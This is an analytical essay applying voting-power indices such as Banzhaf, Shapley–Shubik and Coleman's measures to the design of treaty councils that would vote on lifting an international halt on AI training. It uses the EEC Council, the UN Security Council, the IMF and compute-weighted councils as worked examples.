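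Small differences in the treaty's wording could determine whether Luxembourg's vote counted. The European Social Fund, which helped to pay for retraining and resettling workers, came under both rules. The Council laid down the fund's detailed conditions on a proposal of the Commission, so Luxembourg's vote was irrelevant. But after a transitional period the Council could also end the fund's assistance, and this required the Commission's opinion rather than a proposal. Read literally, that put the decision under the four-state rule. The same rule seems to have covered the pay of the Commission's members and the Community's judges, because the relevant article doesn't mention a proposal.

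On other questions Luxembourg was as powerful as France. Each state had one vote where the treaty specified no other majority, and all six had to agree if the Council wanted to amend a Commission proposal. Mayer adds that every state had a veto until the end of 1965, under transitional arrangements. France boycotted the Council that year, and the compromise that followed in 1966 gave each state an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake. By this account, for most of the period in which it was supposedly powerless, Luxembourg could have stopped a decision it cared enough about. It may also have gained influence by acting with Belgium and the Netherlands, though that influence would have come from the states' behaviour rather than the voting rule.

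Luxembourg had no power under one of the Council's voting rules, but it was not powerless in the Council as a whole. An audit of a council on AI would also need to calculate power separately for each rule. If a treaty let the council raise the training limit either on its secretariat's recommendation or on its own initiative, with different majorities, each route would need its own table of voting power.

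### Influence over a decision or a share in a prize

For the 1958 Council, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices differ by less than one percentage point. But they are based on different ideas of what power is, and in some councils they give very different results.

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as influence from power as a share in a prize. Influence is the ability to affect whether a proposal passes. In this view, members vote for the policy they prefer, and the result applies to everyone. The Banzhaf measure quantifies this kind of power, and it makes sense even if members don't strike deals.

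The Shapley–Shubik index builds on Shapley's earlier work on games where players form coalitions and divide the proceeds. Shapley had worked out what a player could expect to earn, on average, in such a game. He and Shubik applied the result to voting by treating a successful vote as a fixed prize that the winners share. On this view, members want to be on the winning side to get a share of the prize, and their voting power is the share they can expect. The members' index values must add up to 1 because their expected shares make up the whole prize.

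Coleman objected to this in 1971. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, quote his argument that the usual problem is "controlling the action of the collectivity", not dividing spoils. A law or resolution has consequences that the winners cannot divide among themselves. He allowed for exceptions, such as a party convention choosing a candidate who will be able to reward the delegations that backed him.

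A vote to lift a halt on AI development is much closer to Coleman's usual case. If the vote passes, developers may train larger models, and the risks and benefits also reach states that voted "no" or had no vote. The Banzhaf measure is therefore the natural first choice for an audit. Company votes also provide some evidence for it. Felsenthal and Machover report that in corporations with a few very large shareholders and many small ones, the Banzhaf index matched experts' judgement of the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

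Suppose instead that the council released a fixed quantity of training permits, and that the states voting for the release divided them among themselves. The permits would then be a prize, and the Shapley–Shubik index would be the better guide. In the council with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a quota of 51, it would give A two-thirds of the permits and B and C one-sixth each. The same would be true of access to a jointly owned computing centre, if the winning coalition could decide who got in. But if the treaty fixes every state's allocation in advance, regardless of how that state votes, there is no such prize, and the council is still deciding a yes-or-no question.

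Real votes could fall in between. A government might support lifting the halt in exchange for a supply of advanced chips, which would make some of the benefits private even though the decision affected everybody. An auditor who expects such deals could calculate both indices and check whether the conclusions differ.

The Shapley–Shubik index has critics even when it is used for dividing a prize. Felsenthal and Machover suspect that this kind of power can't be defined consistently in mathematical terms, because there is no satisfactory general theory of how more than two parties bargain. Kovács and colleagues cite work by Le Breton, Montero and Zaporozhets, who rejected both indices for votes that divide something up and preferred the nucleolus. This is roughly the division that keeps the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible. Under the 1958 Council's main rule, the nucleolus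 gives each large state 25%, Belgium and the Netherlands 12.5% each, and Luxembourg nothing.

There is also a way to read the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. As Mayer explains, the Banzhaf measure treats all coalitions as equally likely, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index treats all *sizes* of coalition as equally likely, and then all coalitions of a given size. In 1977 Philip Straffin showed how the Shapley–Shubik pattern could arise without any prize. Suppose every member votes "yes" with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the other "yes" voters are exactly the $s$ members of a coalition $S$ is then

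$$\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s-1}\,dp = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

which is the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

This might describe a lifting vote well. Reassuring safety tests would make most governments more willing to relax the halt, and an alarming accident would make most less willing, so their votes would tend to move together. Felsenthal and Machover object that the result no longer measures the power that comes from the rule alone, because it assumes that members behave like clones. Their objection seems right for an audit of the text. But the coin tosses behind the Banzhaf measure are not a forecast either, and it is useful to know whether a finding still holds when votes are correlated.

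A high quota can make the two indices differ greatly. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, calculated both for all 188 members of the IMF. With a quota of 85%, turning one set of figures into the other would mean moving about 26% of the total power between members, compared with about 16% with a quota of 50%.

The United States and Japan illustrate why. Their Banzhaf indices are almost the same at the 85% quota, even though only the United States can block a decision alone. If every member votes by coin toss, coalitions with 85% of the votes are extremely rare. Most of them have barely enough votes, and Japan's departure would defeat nearly all of those. The Shapley–Shubik index gives much more weight to coalitions that include almost every member, where the United States is still decisive and Japan usually isn't. In a council with a high quota for lifting a halt,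 members with and without a veto could also have similar Banzhaf indices, and an auditor who looked only at that index might conclude that a veto was worth very little.

The indices rank the members in the same order whenever the rule has a single set of weights and a single quota, but they may not when it has several conditions. Kovács and colleagues found a rare case in which the two indices ranked countries differently when they examined how admitting new members would affect the EU's Council.

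### Councils too large to count by hand

For a small council, a computer can check every coalition, a method called enumeration. Each extra member doubles the number of coalitions. Thirty-three members can form 8.6 billion, which a computer can list, though slowly. The IMF's 188 members can form about $4 \times 10^{56}$, too many for any computer to list.

An analyst can avoid listing the coalitions by counting how many have each vote total. To find how often Belgium is decisive, the analyst only needs the number of coalitions of the other five states that have 10 or 11 votes, because those are the totals that Belgium's 2 votes would raise to 12 or more. The table builds up these counts one state at a time.

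| Coalitions with this many votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| add France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| add Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| add the Netherlands | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| add Luxembourg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

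Each new state can stay out of a coalition or join it. To add a state with $w$ votes, the analyst therefore takes each number in the row above and adds the number $w$ places to its left. For example, when the Netherlands joins with 2 votes, the 3 coalitions with 8 votes also produce 3 with 10. The last row shows 3 coalitions with 10 votes and 3 with 11, so Belgium is decisive 6 times, as before. Programmers call this method dynamic programming.

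A *generating function* expresses the same count as algebra. Each state becomes a factor $(1 + x^{w})$, where the 1 stands for staying out and $x^{w}$ for joining with $w$ votes. Multiplying the factors for everyone except Luxembourg gives

$$(1+x^4)^3(1+x^2)^2 = 1 + 2x^2 + 4x^4 + 6x^6 + 6x^8 + 6x^{10} + 4x^{12} + 2x^{14} + x^{16}$$

The number in front of each power of $x$ is the number of coalitions with that many votes. There is no $x^{11}$, so Luxembourg is never decisive. *Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) outlined algorithms based on such functions and also examined the Community's Council.

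The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on how many members a coalition has, so the program must keep a separate count for each combination of total votes and number of members. The same counts handle the four-state rule, which also depends on the number of states.

With $n$ members and a quota of $q$, dynamic programming takes roughly $nq$ steps to compute all members' Banzhaf indices and $n^2q$ to compute their Shapley–Shubik indices. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reduced these to about $n + q\log q$ and $nq\log q$ with the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for multiplying long polynomials. The older method is fast enough for any plausible treaty. On an ordinary computer, Kurz computed exact Banzhaf indices for the whole IMF in less than 3 seconds and Shapley–Shubik indices in less than 7 minutes. For a body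 of 1,000 members, Kurz estimates 8 minutes for the Banzhaf indices and 4 days for the Shapley–Shubik indices.

These times depend on the number of members and the size of the weights, and no known method is fast for every set of weights. A council that expressed compute shares to eight decimal places would be much slower to analyse than one that gave out 1,000 votes. Rounding the shares speeds up the calculation, but it can turn a member into a null player or give a null player some power. The analyst should therefore use exactly the votes that the treaty assigns, and the treaty should specify how it rounds shares into votes.

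Anyone writing a program to calculate voting power can test it on the 1958 Council first, because definitions vary and published formulas contain slips. Kakimura and Terai divide by $2^n$ instead of $2^{n-1}$, which halves every Banzhaf measure and gives France 15.6%. One of Kurz's formulas for the Shapley–Shubik index omits the division by $n!$, so France would score 168 instead of 23.3%. One of Kakimura and Terai's sums starts one vote too low and would give Luxembourg a Shapley–Shubik index of 10%, though their algorithm uses a different formula.

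## Great-power seats and vetoes: the power to lift and the power to block

The council with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes had the same table of voting power whether the halt continued or lapsed by default, because the Banzhaf measure counts how often a member can change the result and ignores which way it changes. But if a failed vote leaves the halt in place, the direction matters a great deal, and one figure can't describe both the power to block a proposal and the power to get it passed. A government that fears lifting the halt too early wants to be able to defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass, while one that is losing money to the halt wants to be able to rescue a proposal that would otherwise fail.

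### Coleman's three measures

Coleman separated the two powers in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, formally published in 1971). *Voting Power* (2012) credits him as perhaps the first in the field to see the difference. He defined one measure for the whole body and two for each member. As before, $n$ is the number of members and $\eta_i$ is the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is decisive. The number of winning coalitions is $\omega$.

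The *power to act* is the share of all coalitions that win:

$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{2^n}$$

A member's *power to block* is the share of winning coalitions that it can defeat by switching to "no":

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\omega}$$

Its *power to initiate* is the share of losing coalitions that it can rescue by switching to "yes":

$$\gamma_i^* = \frac{\eta_i}{2^n-\omega}$$

If every member votes by coin toss, all three measures are probabilities. The power to act is the chance that a proposal passes. The other two are the chances that a member is decisive, given that the proposal passed and given that it failed. The word "initiate" is slightly misleading, because the measure doesn't cover the right to put a proposal on the agenda. A member can have a high power to initiate even in a council that votes only on proposals from its secretariat.

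For the four-member council, the two clauses now look very different:

| | Halt continues by default: block | Halt continues by default: initiate | Halt lapses by default: block | Halt lapses by default: initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 votes) | 100% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| B (30 votes) | 60% | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| C, D (20 and 10 votes) | 20% | 9% | 9% | 20% |

Changing the default swaps each member's power to block with its power to initiate. The power to act rises from 5/16 to 11/16.

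The three measures and the Banzhaf measure $\psi_i$ fit together exactly:

$$\psi_i = 2\alpha\gamma_i = 2(1-\alpha)\gamma_i^*$$

The Banzhaf measure is therefore the harmonic mean of the power to block and the power to initiate, an average that falls closer to the smaller of the two. All three figures are equal when exactly half of all coalitions win, as with a simple majority of an odd number of equal members. They differ under supermajority rules, which most proposals for a lifting vote include.

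Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, complains that many writers nevertheless treated Coleman's measures as the Banzhaf index under another name. Rescaling either measure so that the members' figures add up to 1 does give the Banzhaf index, but it loses the information Coleman wanted, including how easily the body can act.

One of Coleman's examples was a fire alarm. Anyone in the building can set it off, so each person's power to initiate is 100% and their power to block is close to zero. He made a similar point about farmers along a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, but cleaning it up probably takes a majority. Without a halt, AI developers are in much the same position as the farmers.

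### Four councils compared

Suppose any one of four councils could hold the vote to lift the halt. The first two each have fifteen equal members. The first needs eight votes, which is a majority when all members attend, under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second needs ten, the two-thirds that the same draft requires for exemptions. The third copies the UN Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. The fourth is the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, in which the United States and China must agree.

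Each Security Council member formally has one vote, so the weights have to represent the vetoes. In *Squaring the circle?*, Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011) write the rule as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], where 39 is the number of votes needed to pass a resolution, each permanent member has 7 and each elected member has 1. The five permanent members and any four elected ones have exactly 39 votes. If one permanent member is missing, all the others together have only 38.

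A winning coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members. The elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, and in 176 of these fewer than four vote "yes", so 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions win. Each permanent member is decisive in all 848. An elected member is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote "yes", which can happen in 84 ways.

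| Council | Power to act | Member | Banzhaf measure | Power to block | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 50% | any | 20.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 10 of 15 | 15.1% | any | 12.2% | 40.5% | 7.2% |
| Security Council rule | 2.6% | permanent | 5.2% | 100% | 2.7% |
| | | elected | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Both of 2 | 25% | either | 50% | 100% | 33.3% |

Raising the quota from eight votes to ten roughly doubles each member's power to block and cuts its power to initiate to about a third of its former level. A government that only wanted to prevent a hasty relaxation would welcome this change, even though its Banzhaf measure falls. The higher quota can also matter indirectly, because the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires two-thirds to appoint a director-general, who proposes changes to the training limit. Six members could therefore leave the post vacant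 when a term ended. With nobody to propose a higher limit, the halt might continue even if nine members wanted to relax it.

The Security Council's power to act is low mainly because of the vetoes. Coleman considered the Council nearly immobilised from the start, and Hosli and colleagues put its power to act at 2.78% before its enlargement in 1965 and 2.59% after. With the same nine-vote quota and no vetoes, the figure would be 30.4%. In 2012, a draft resolution on Syria failed because Russia and China voted against it, though the other thirteen members voted for it.

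They also calculated that an African Union proposal to give six more countries permanent seats with vetoes would cut the power to act to 0.05%, while a 24-member council with no vetoes, in which fourteen votes were enough, would have 27%. Under the Security Council rule, giving a veto to just one elected member to secure its signature would cut the number of winning coalitions from 848 to 466. In a council that works by consensus, each new seat halves the power to act.

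Elected members of the Security Council can't do much individually, but any seven of the ten can block a resolution together. The other three and the five permanent members have only eight votes, and a resolution needs nine.

#### What a great power gives up for a veto

A state that expected to want the halt lifted might do better with an ordinary vote in a majority council than with a veto on a Security Council model. The last column of the table shows that if proposals needed eight of fifteen votes to pass, the United States could make about a fifth of failing proposals pass by changing its vote. With a veto on the Security Council model, it could do this for fewer than 3%, because four other countries would have vetoes too.

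John Maynard Keynes made this argument during the negotiations over the International Monetary Fund in 1943, as Leech recounts. The American plan required four-fifths of the votes for major decisions, so that the United States, with about a third of the votes, could block them. Keynes objected that the rule would limit the Americans' power to make changes as much as it would help them block changes they disliked. For example, the gold-producing countries might prevent the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar, even if a flood of gold had made this necessary.

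The Americans got their way, but Leech's calculations for the IMF's five largest members support Keynes's argument. At the 85% quota, every measure of power is close to zero for all five, except the American power to block, which is 100%. In separate work on the votes of 1999, Leech found that the United States had considerably more power over ordinary decisions than its 17% of the votes would suggest, and that the special majorities limited this power.

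The American choice could still have been rational, even if Keynes was right. The United States did not yet trust the new institutions, and a country in that position may care much more about stopping bad decisions than about obtaining good ones. The same could be true of a government that regards lifting the halt as a risk to its survival. Such a government should still know that it is giving up some of its power to get the halt lifted.

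#### Two members, or a few more

The two-member council's power to act is 25%, even though both members have a veto. This is higher than that of the fifteen-member council with a two-thirds rule, because each government needs to persuade only one other. Scher and colleagues wanted few parties to the decision for a similar reason, to keep the agreement flexible. They expect that other powerful states might join the council later. If members decided by consensus, the power to act would fall to 12.5% with three members and 3.1% with five.

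Their draft also applies the two-member rule to individual projects. Inspectors from both countries must approve each training run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP before it starts. Each country could therefore block its rival's runs in that range one by one, as well as any increase in the general limit.

The 25% rests on the assumption that the two governments vote independently, which is doubtful for the United States and China. Hosli and colleagues calculated how closely the five permanent members' votes in the UN General Assembly had matched between 1946 and 2002, counting abstentions as "no". On a scale from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always the same), the United States and China scored −0.23 over the whole period and −0.50 after 1990. If each votes "yes" half the time and their correlation is $c$, both vote "yes" with probability

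$$\frac{1+c}{4}$$

A correlation of −0.50 would cut the council's power to act from 25% to 12.5%. Those votes are old and were about other subjects, so the figure is only an illustration.

The same correlations made very little difference for the Security Council itself. The United States, Britain and France tended to vote with each other and against Russia and China, and the effects of these two tendencies nearly cancelled out. This can't happen in a council of two, because there is no third member to offset a disagreement.

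#### Permanent seats without vetoes

The table above understates what the reserved seats without vetoes are worth in the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it compares members already on the council. The other ten seats rotate. If all 193 UN members joined the treaty and the 188 without reserved seats took turns evenly, each of the 188 would have a seat about one year in nineteen. Averaged over time, each one's Banzhaf measure under the eight-vote rule would be 1.1%, compared with 20.9% for the United States or China. Under the Security Council rule, the average ratio would be about 190 to 1.

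Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Equitable representation in councils*, judge the real Security Council by this kind of average. Their standard is that every citizen of the world should have the same expected influence, which depends on both how powerful their country's seat is and how often the country holds it. They also treat abstention as a third option. By this standard, Britain has about 21 times as much voting power as it should, and China, with its much larger population, about 3.8 times. Dominica has less than 1% of its fair share. But they don't conclude that equity rules out vetoes, since a country with a veto could in principle hold a seat less often.

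### Ten times as powerful, or a hundred

By the Banzhaf measure, a permanent member of the Security Council is about 10 times as powerful as an elected one (848 to 84). By the Shapley–Shubik index, it is about 105 times as powerful (19.6% to 0.19%).

Whether the 1965 enlargement helped a typical elected member depends on the index used. The member's Banzhaf measure rose slightly, from 0.49% to 0.51%, but its Shapley–Shubik index fell from 0.22%, the figure in Gonit Sora's mathematics blog post *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*.

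The cause is the same as for the United States and Japan at the IMF. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) points out that near-unanimity almost never happens under the Banzhaf assumptions. The Shapley–Shubik index instead treats every number of "yes" votes as equally likely.

An elected member is decisive only if exactly eight others vote "yes", including all five permanent members. The Shapley–Shubik calculation treats every number of other "yes" votes from 0 to 14 as equally likely, so the chance of exactly eight is 1 in 15. Eight of the fourteen others can vote "yes" in 3,003 ways, and only 84 of these include all the permanent members. An elected member's chance of being decisive is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.19%.

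A permanent member is decisive in many more situations than an elected member. One of these is when all fourteen others vote "yes", where an elected member's vote could not change the result. The Banzhaf measure counts this situation as one of the 848 coalitions that a permanent member can defeat. The Shapley–Shubik index gives it a probability of 1 in 15, or 6.7%, which is a third of the permanent member's whole index.

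So the choice between "10 times" and "105 times" depends on whether near-unanimous votes are likely. If they are, the ability to block a proposal the rest of the world supports matters most.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, approach the disagreement differently, by proposing five conditions that they think any reasonable measure should meet when some members have vetoes. The Banzhaf measure fails four of them and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two.

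One of the conditions compares a veto player with a dictator, a member who decides everything alone and has a power of 100%. If nine members can pass a proposal together and one of them has a veto, that member should have at least a ninth of a dictator's power, or 11.1%. A permanent member of the Security Council has a Banzhaf measure of only 5.2%, which is below this minimum, but a Shapley–Shubik index of 19.6%. This fits the impression that the Banzhaf measure understates the power of a veto.

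Another condition is that adding a member with a veto, without otherwise changing the rule, should not change the old members' power relative to one another, at least when they vote "yes". In the council with 50, 49 and 1 votes and a quota of 51, the largest member, A, has three times B's power by the Banzhaf measure and four times by the Shapley–Shubik index. Adding a fourth member with a veto leaves the Banzhaf ratio at three but raises the Shapley–Shubik ratio to five. Felsenthal and Machover rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence partly because it failed a similar test. Abizadeh and Vetta think that test was too strict, but the index also fails the revised version.

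Only a third measure, which Abizadeh and Vetta devised themselves, meets all five conditions. Their Recursive Measure gives a member partial credit when it gets the result it voted for without being decisive. In the two-member council, if both governments vote "no", neither is decisive, because the proposal would still fail if one switched. The Banzhaf measure gives them no credit for this, but the Recursive Measure gives each half credit because either could have blocked the proposal alone. Averaged over the four possible votes, each government's power is 62.5%, compared with 50% under the Banzhaf measure, and 37.5 percentage points of the 62.5% come from voting "no".

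An analyst can audit a lifting vote without settling this dispute. Negotiators are likely to ask about the power to block and the power to initiate, and the analyst can report both for each kind of seat. If someone insists on a single ratio between permanent and elected members, giving both 10 and 105 would be more honest than choosing one.

#### When a permanent member abstains

All the Security Council figures so far assume that a resolution passes only if every permanent member votes "yes". The UN Charter requires their "concurring" votes, and delegates at the conference that drafted it understood an abstention to have much the same effect as a "no". According to Hosli and colleagues, practice changed after a precedent set by the Soviet Union, and a permanent member now has to vote "no" to use its veto. In theory, nine elected members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members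 abstained.

Suppose every member is equally likely to vote "yes", vote "no" or abstain. A resolution then passes 0.18% of the time if all permanent members have to vote "yes", and 1.02% of the time if they only have to avoid voting "no". The practice of letting permanent members abstain without blocking a resolution therefore makes it more than five times as likely to pass. Both figures are below 2.6% because each member now votes "yes" only a third of the time. A treaty that copied the word "concurring" would leave open which rule applied to a vote on ending the halt.

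### Voting again after a failure

A lifting vote that fails can come back the next month. If a proposal passes with probability $\alpha$ each time and the votes are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

The last column below supposes that one member votes "no" every time while the others keep tossing coins.

| Council | One vote | Ten votes | Ten votes, with one permanent opponent |
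|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 10 of 15 | 15.1% | 80.5% | 61.0% |
| Security Council rule | 2.6% | 23.1% | 0% if it has a veto, 21.0% if not |
| Both of 2 | 25% | 94.4% | 0% |

Under this model, a two-thirds rule fails to preserve the halt about 80% of the time over ten votes, even though it looks like a strong safeguard in a single vote. The halt would have an even chance of surviving about four votes under the two-thirds rule and about 26 under the Security Council rule. The last column also separates two kinds of protection that the power to act combines. A high quota makes each vote less likely to lift the halt, but a single determined opponent can only delay that outcome, whereas a veto lets the same opponent block it for as long as it likes.

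Repeated votes are not independent in practice, because most governments that opposed lifting the halt in March would still oppose it in April. If nobody ever changed position, ten votes would have the same result as one, and the chance of success under the Security Council rule would stay at 2.6%. Members also tend to avoid votes they expect to lose. Hosli and colleagues observe that the Security Council usually doesn't vote on an issue if it is likely to fail, so "no" votes are rare there.

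During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States had the same formal power to block resolutions but used it differently. Hosli and colleagues quote a count by Russett, O'Neill and Sutterlin, in which the Soviet Union cast 105 vetoes before 1970 and the United States cast none. The United States could usually find enough allies to stop a resolution before it came to a vote, and the isolated Soviet Union could not. After 1970 the pattern reversed, and by the 1997 count the United States had cast 70 vetoes and the Soviet Union or Russia 19.

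Repeated attempts are also more likely to succeed than they are in the model because sponsors can rewrite a proposal after learning who objects to it. In 2004 France presented a Security Council draft on children in armed conflict, based on a report that listed the countries affected. Britain and Russia objected because the list included Northern Ireland and Chechnya. In closed talks the members changed "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern", and the resolution passed unanimously. If a tenfold increase in a training limit were blocked, its sponsors could similarly propose a twofold increase, and then another.

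Sponsors can also wait for the right moment. If governments' opinions move together, the Shapley–Shubik assumptions describe their votes better than independent coin tosses do. Antonakakis and colleagues give a formula, due to Paterson, for the power to act under those assumptions. For the Security Council rule, that power is 16.5%, compared with 2.6% under coin tosses. If the common mood changed completely between votes, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is 84% instead of 23%. Sponsors who could choose the date of each vote would presumably do better still.

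The true chance could therefore be well above or below the figures for ten votes. But if lifting the halt is hard to reverse, supporters need to win only once while opponents need to win every time, whether or not the votes behave like coin tosses. A council that wrongly keeps the halt can correct its mistake at the next meeting, but if it wrongly lifts the halt, developers may by then have trained more capable models and published their weights, the numbers needed to run them. Scher and colleagues regard it as infeasible to stop people from using models once their weights are public. Even reimposing the limit on new training would need another vote, which either government could block in the two-member council.

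Repeated votes make the halt even less likely to last if it lapses by default, because the council must then vote to keep it at each renewal, and a single failure ends it. If fifteen members each voted by coin toss and renewal needed a simple majority, the halt would survive ten renewals about once in a thousand tries.

A drafter can limit repeated attempts without changing the quota or giving anyone a veto. The treaty could set a minimum interval between lifting votes, or require a second vote some months after the first. If the votes were independent, requiring a second vote would cut the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds under the two-thirds rule from about 80% to 21%, slightly below the figure for the Security Council rule. The effect would be much smaller if governments rarely changed their minds, since most majorities would last until the second vote. But a second vote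 would still stop a majority that lasted only a month, the kind sponsors could obtain by timing the first vote well.

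## Votes weighted by computing power: a worked calculation

If votes are weighted by computing power, the state with most of the world's AI chips will have a veto even if the treaty doesn't mention one, because no coalition can win without its votes. If the quota is low, that state may be able to win alone. The other members' power is hard to guess from their weights.

### A council with 75, 15, 5, 3 and 2 votes

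In late 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues) put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. An illustrative council can use these percentages as votes and divide the remaining 5 between two invented members, D and E. Of the 100 votes, A (the United States) then has 75, B (China) 15, C (the European Union) 5, D 3 and E 2.

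At any quota from 51 to 75, A can lift the halt alone. The other four have only 25 votes between them, so they are null players. This range includes a simple majority, two-thirds and three-quarters, which are probably the first quotas a drafter would think of.

Above 75, A needs at least one partner, but nobody can lift the halt without A.

Suppose the quota is 80, so A needs 5 more votes. The other four members can vote in 16 ways, and only three of these bring A too few votes: nobody joins, D joins alone, or E joins alone. The other 13 produce a winning coalition.

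| Members voting "yes" | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 80 | A, C |
| A, D, E | 80 | A, D, E |
| A, C, E | 82 | A, C |
| A, C, D | 83 | A, C |
| A, C, D, E | 85 | A |
| A, B | 90 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 92 | A, B |
| A, B, D | 93 | A, B |
| A, B, C | 95 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 95 | A |
| A, B, C, E | 97 | A |
| A, B, C, D | 98 | A |
| A, B, C, D, E | 100 | A |

A is decisive in all 13 winning coalitions, B and C in three each, and D and E in one each. These add up to 21 decisive positions, so the Banzhaf index is 13/21, or 61.9%, for A, 14.3% each for B and C, and 4.8% each for D and E. The council's power to act is 40.6%, because 13 of the 32 possible coalitions win.

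B has three times as many votes as C but exactly the same power. A needs only 5 more votes, so 10 of B's 15 are surplus. D and E can also supply the 5, but only if both agree.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the five members can arrive in 120 orders. B turns a losing coalition into a winning one if only A has arrived before it (1! × 3! = 6 orders), if only A and D have (2! × 2! = 4), or if only A and E have (another 4). That gives B 14 of the 120 orders, or 11.7%, and C gets the same. D completes a winning coalition only when it arrives after A and E and before B and C, which happens in 4 orders, or 3.3%, and E gets the same. A completes the winning coalition in the remaining 84 orders, so its index is 70%, a larger share than the Banzhaf index gives it.

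### How the quota affects small members

In this council, a higher quota makes a proposal more likely to need a small member's votes at some quotas but not at others, so a small member that asks for a high quota for this reason might be mistaken. The table gives the Banzhaf index in percent at every quota from 51 up, with the power to act in the last column.

| Quota | A (75) | B (15) | C (5) | D (3) | E (2) | Power to act |
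|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–75 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 76–77 | 78.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 46.9 |
| 78 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 43.8 |
| 79–80 | 61.9 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 40.6 |
| 81–82 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 34.4 |
| 83 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 31.3 |
| 84–85 | 47.4 | 36.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 28.1 |
| 86–90 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
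| 91–92 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 21.9 |
| 93 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 18.8 |
| 94–95 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| 96–97 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| 98 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 99–100 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 3.1 |

As the quota rises from 75 to 95 in steps of five, C's index is 0, 14.3%, 5.3%, 0 and 20%. C's power to block rises and falls at the same steps, with values of 0, 23%, 11%, 0 and 60%.

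At a quota of 80, C can supply all the votes A lacks. At 85, A lacks 10 votes, which B can still supply alone but C can supply only together with D and E. From 86 upward, C, D and E together can't give A enough votes, so B becomes indispensable. A and B have exactly 90 votes between them, so at quotas from 86 to 90 they need nobody else, and C, D and E are null players despite holding a tenth of the votes. The council then works like the two-member council that Scher and colleagues proposed for the United States and China. At a quota of 91, A and B need a third member, which can be any of the other three.

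B has the most to gain from bargaining over the quota. Raising the quota from 80 to 86 makes B as powerful as A instead of only as powerful as C, and increases its power to block from 23% to 100%. A government in B's position would be making a mistake if it concentrated on getting a few more votes for itself and let the others choose the quota.

Small changes in the quota can remove or restore E's power. At a quota of 77, E has as much power as B. At 78 it is a null player, because its 2 votes would matter only if the other "yes" votes came to 76 or 77, and no combination of A, B, C and D gives either total. At 79 it has some power again. Negotiators would probably regard the difference between these quotas as trivial.

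A high quota gives a small member a veto only when the quota is close to unanimity. C gets a veto at 96, D at 98 and E only at 99, when every member has one. At 99, the council's power to act is 3.1%. That may not bother a member that wants to keep the halt, but a member that wants some influence over when the halt ends has gained very little.

### Estimates of each country's share

The 75, 15 and 5 are rounded figures from 2025, and other ways of counting give different ones. Most published shares are based on counts by the research group Epoch AI, which has produced several.

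The blueprint's percentages come from Epoch AI's data on large clusters of AI chips, grouped by the country where the clusters were located in May 2025. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States "controls" about 75% of world capacity, but a count by location doesn't establish control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the data, points out that many clusters are available remotely through cloud services, so their location doesn't necessarily determine who uses them.

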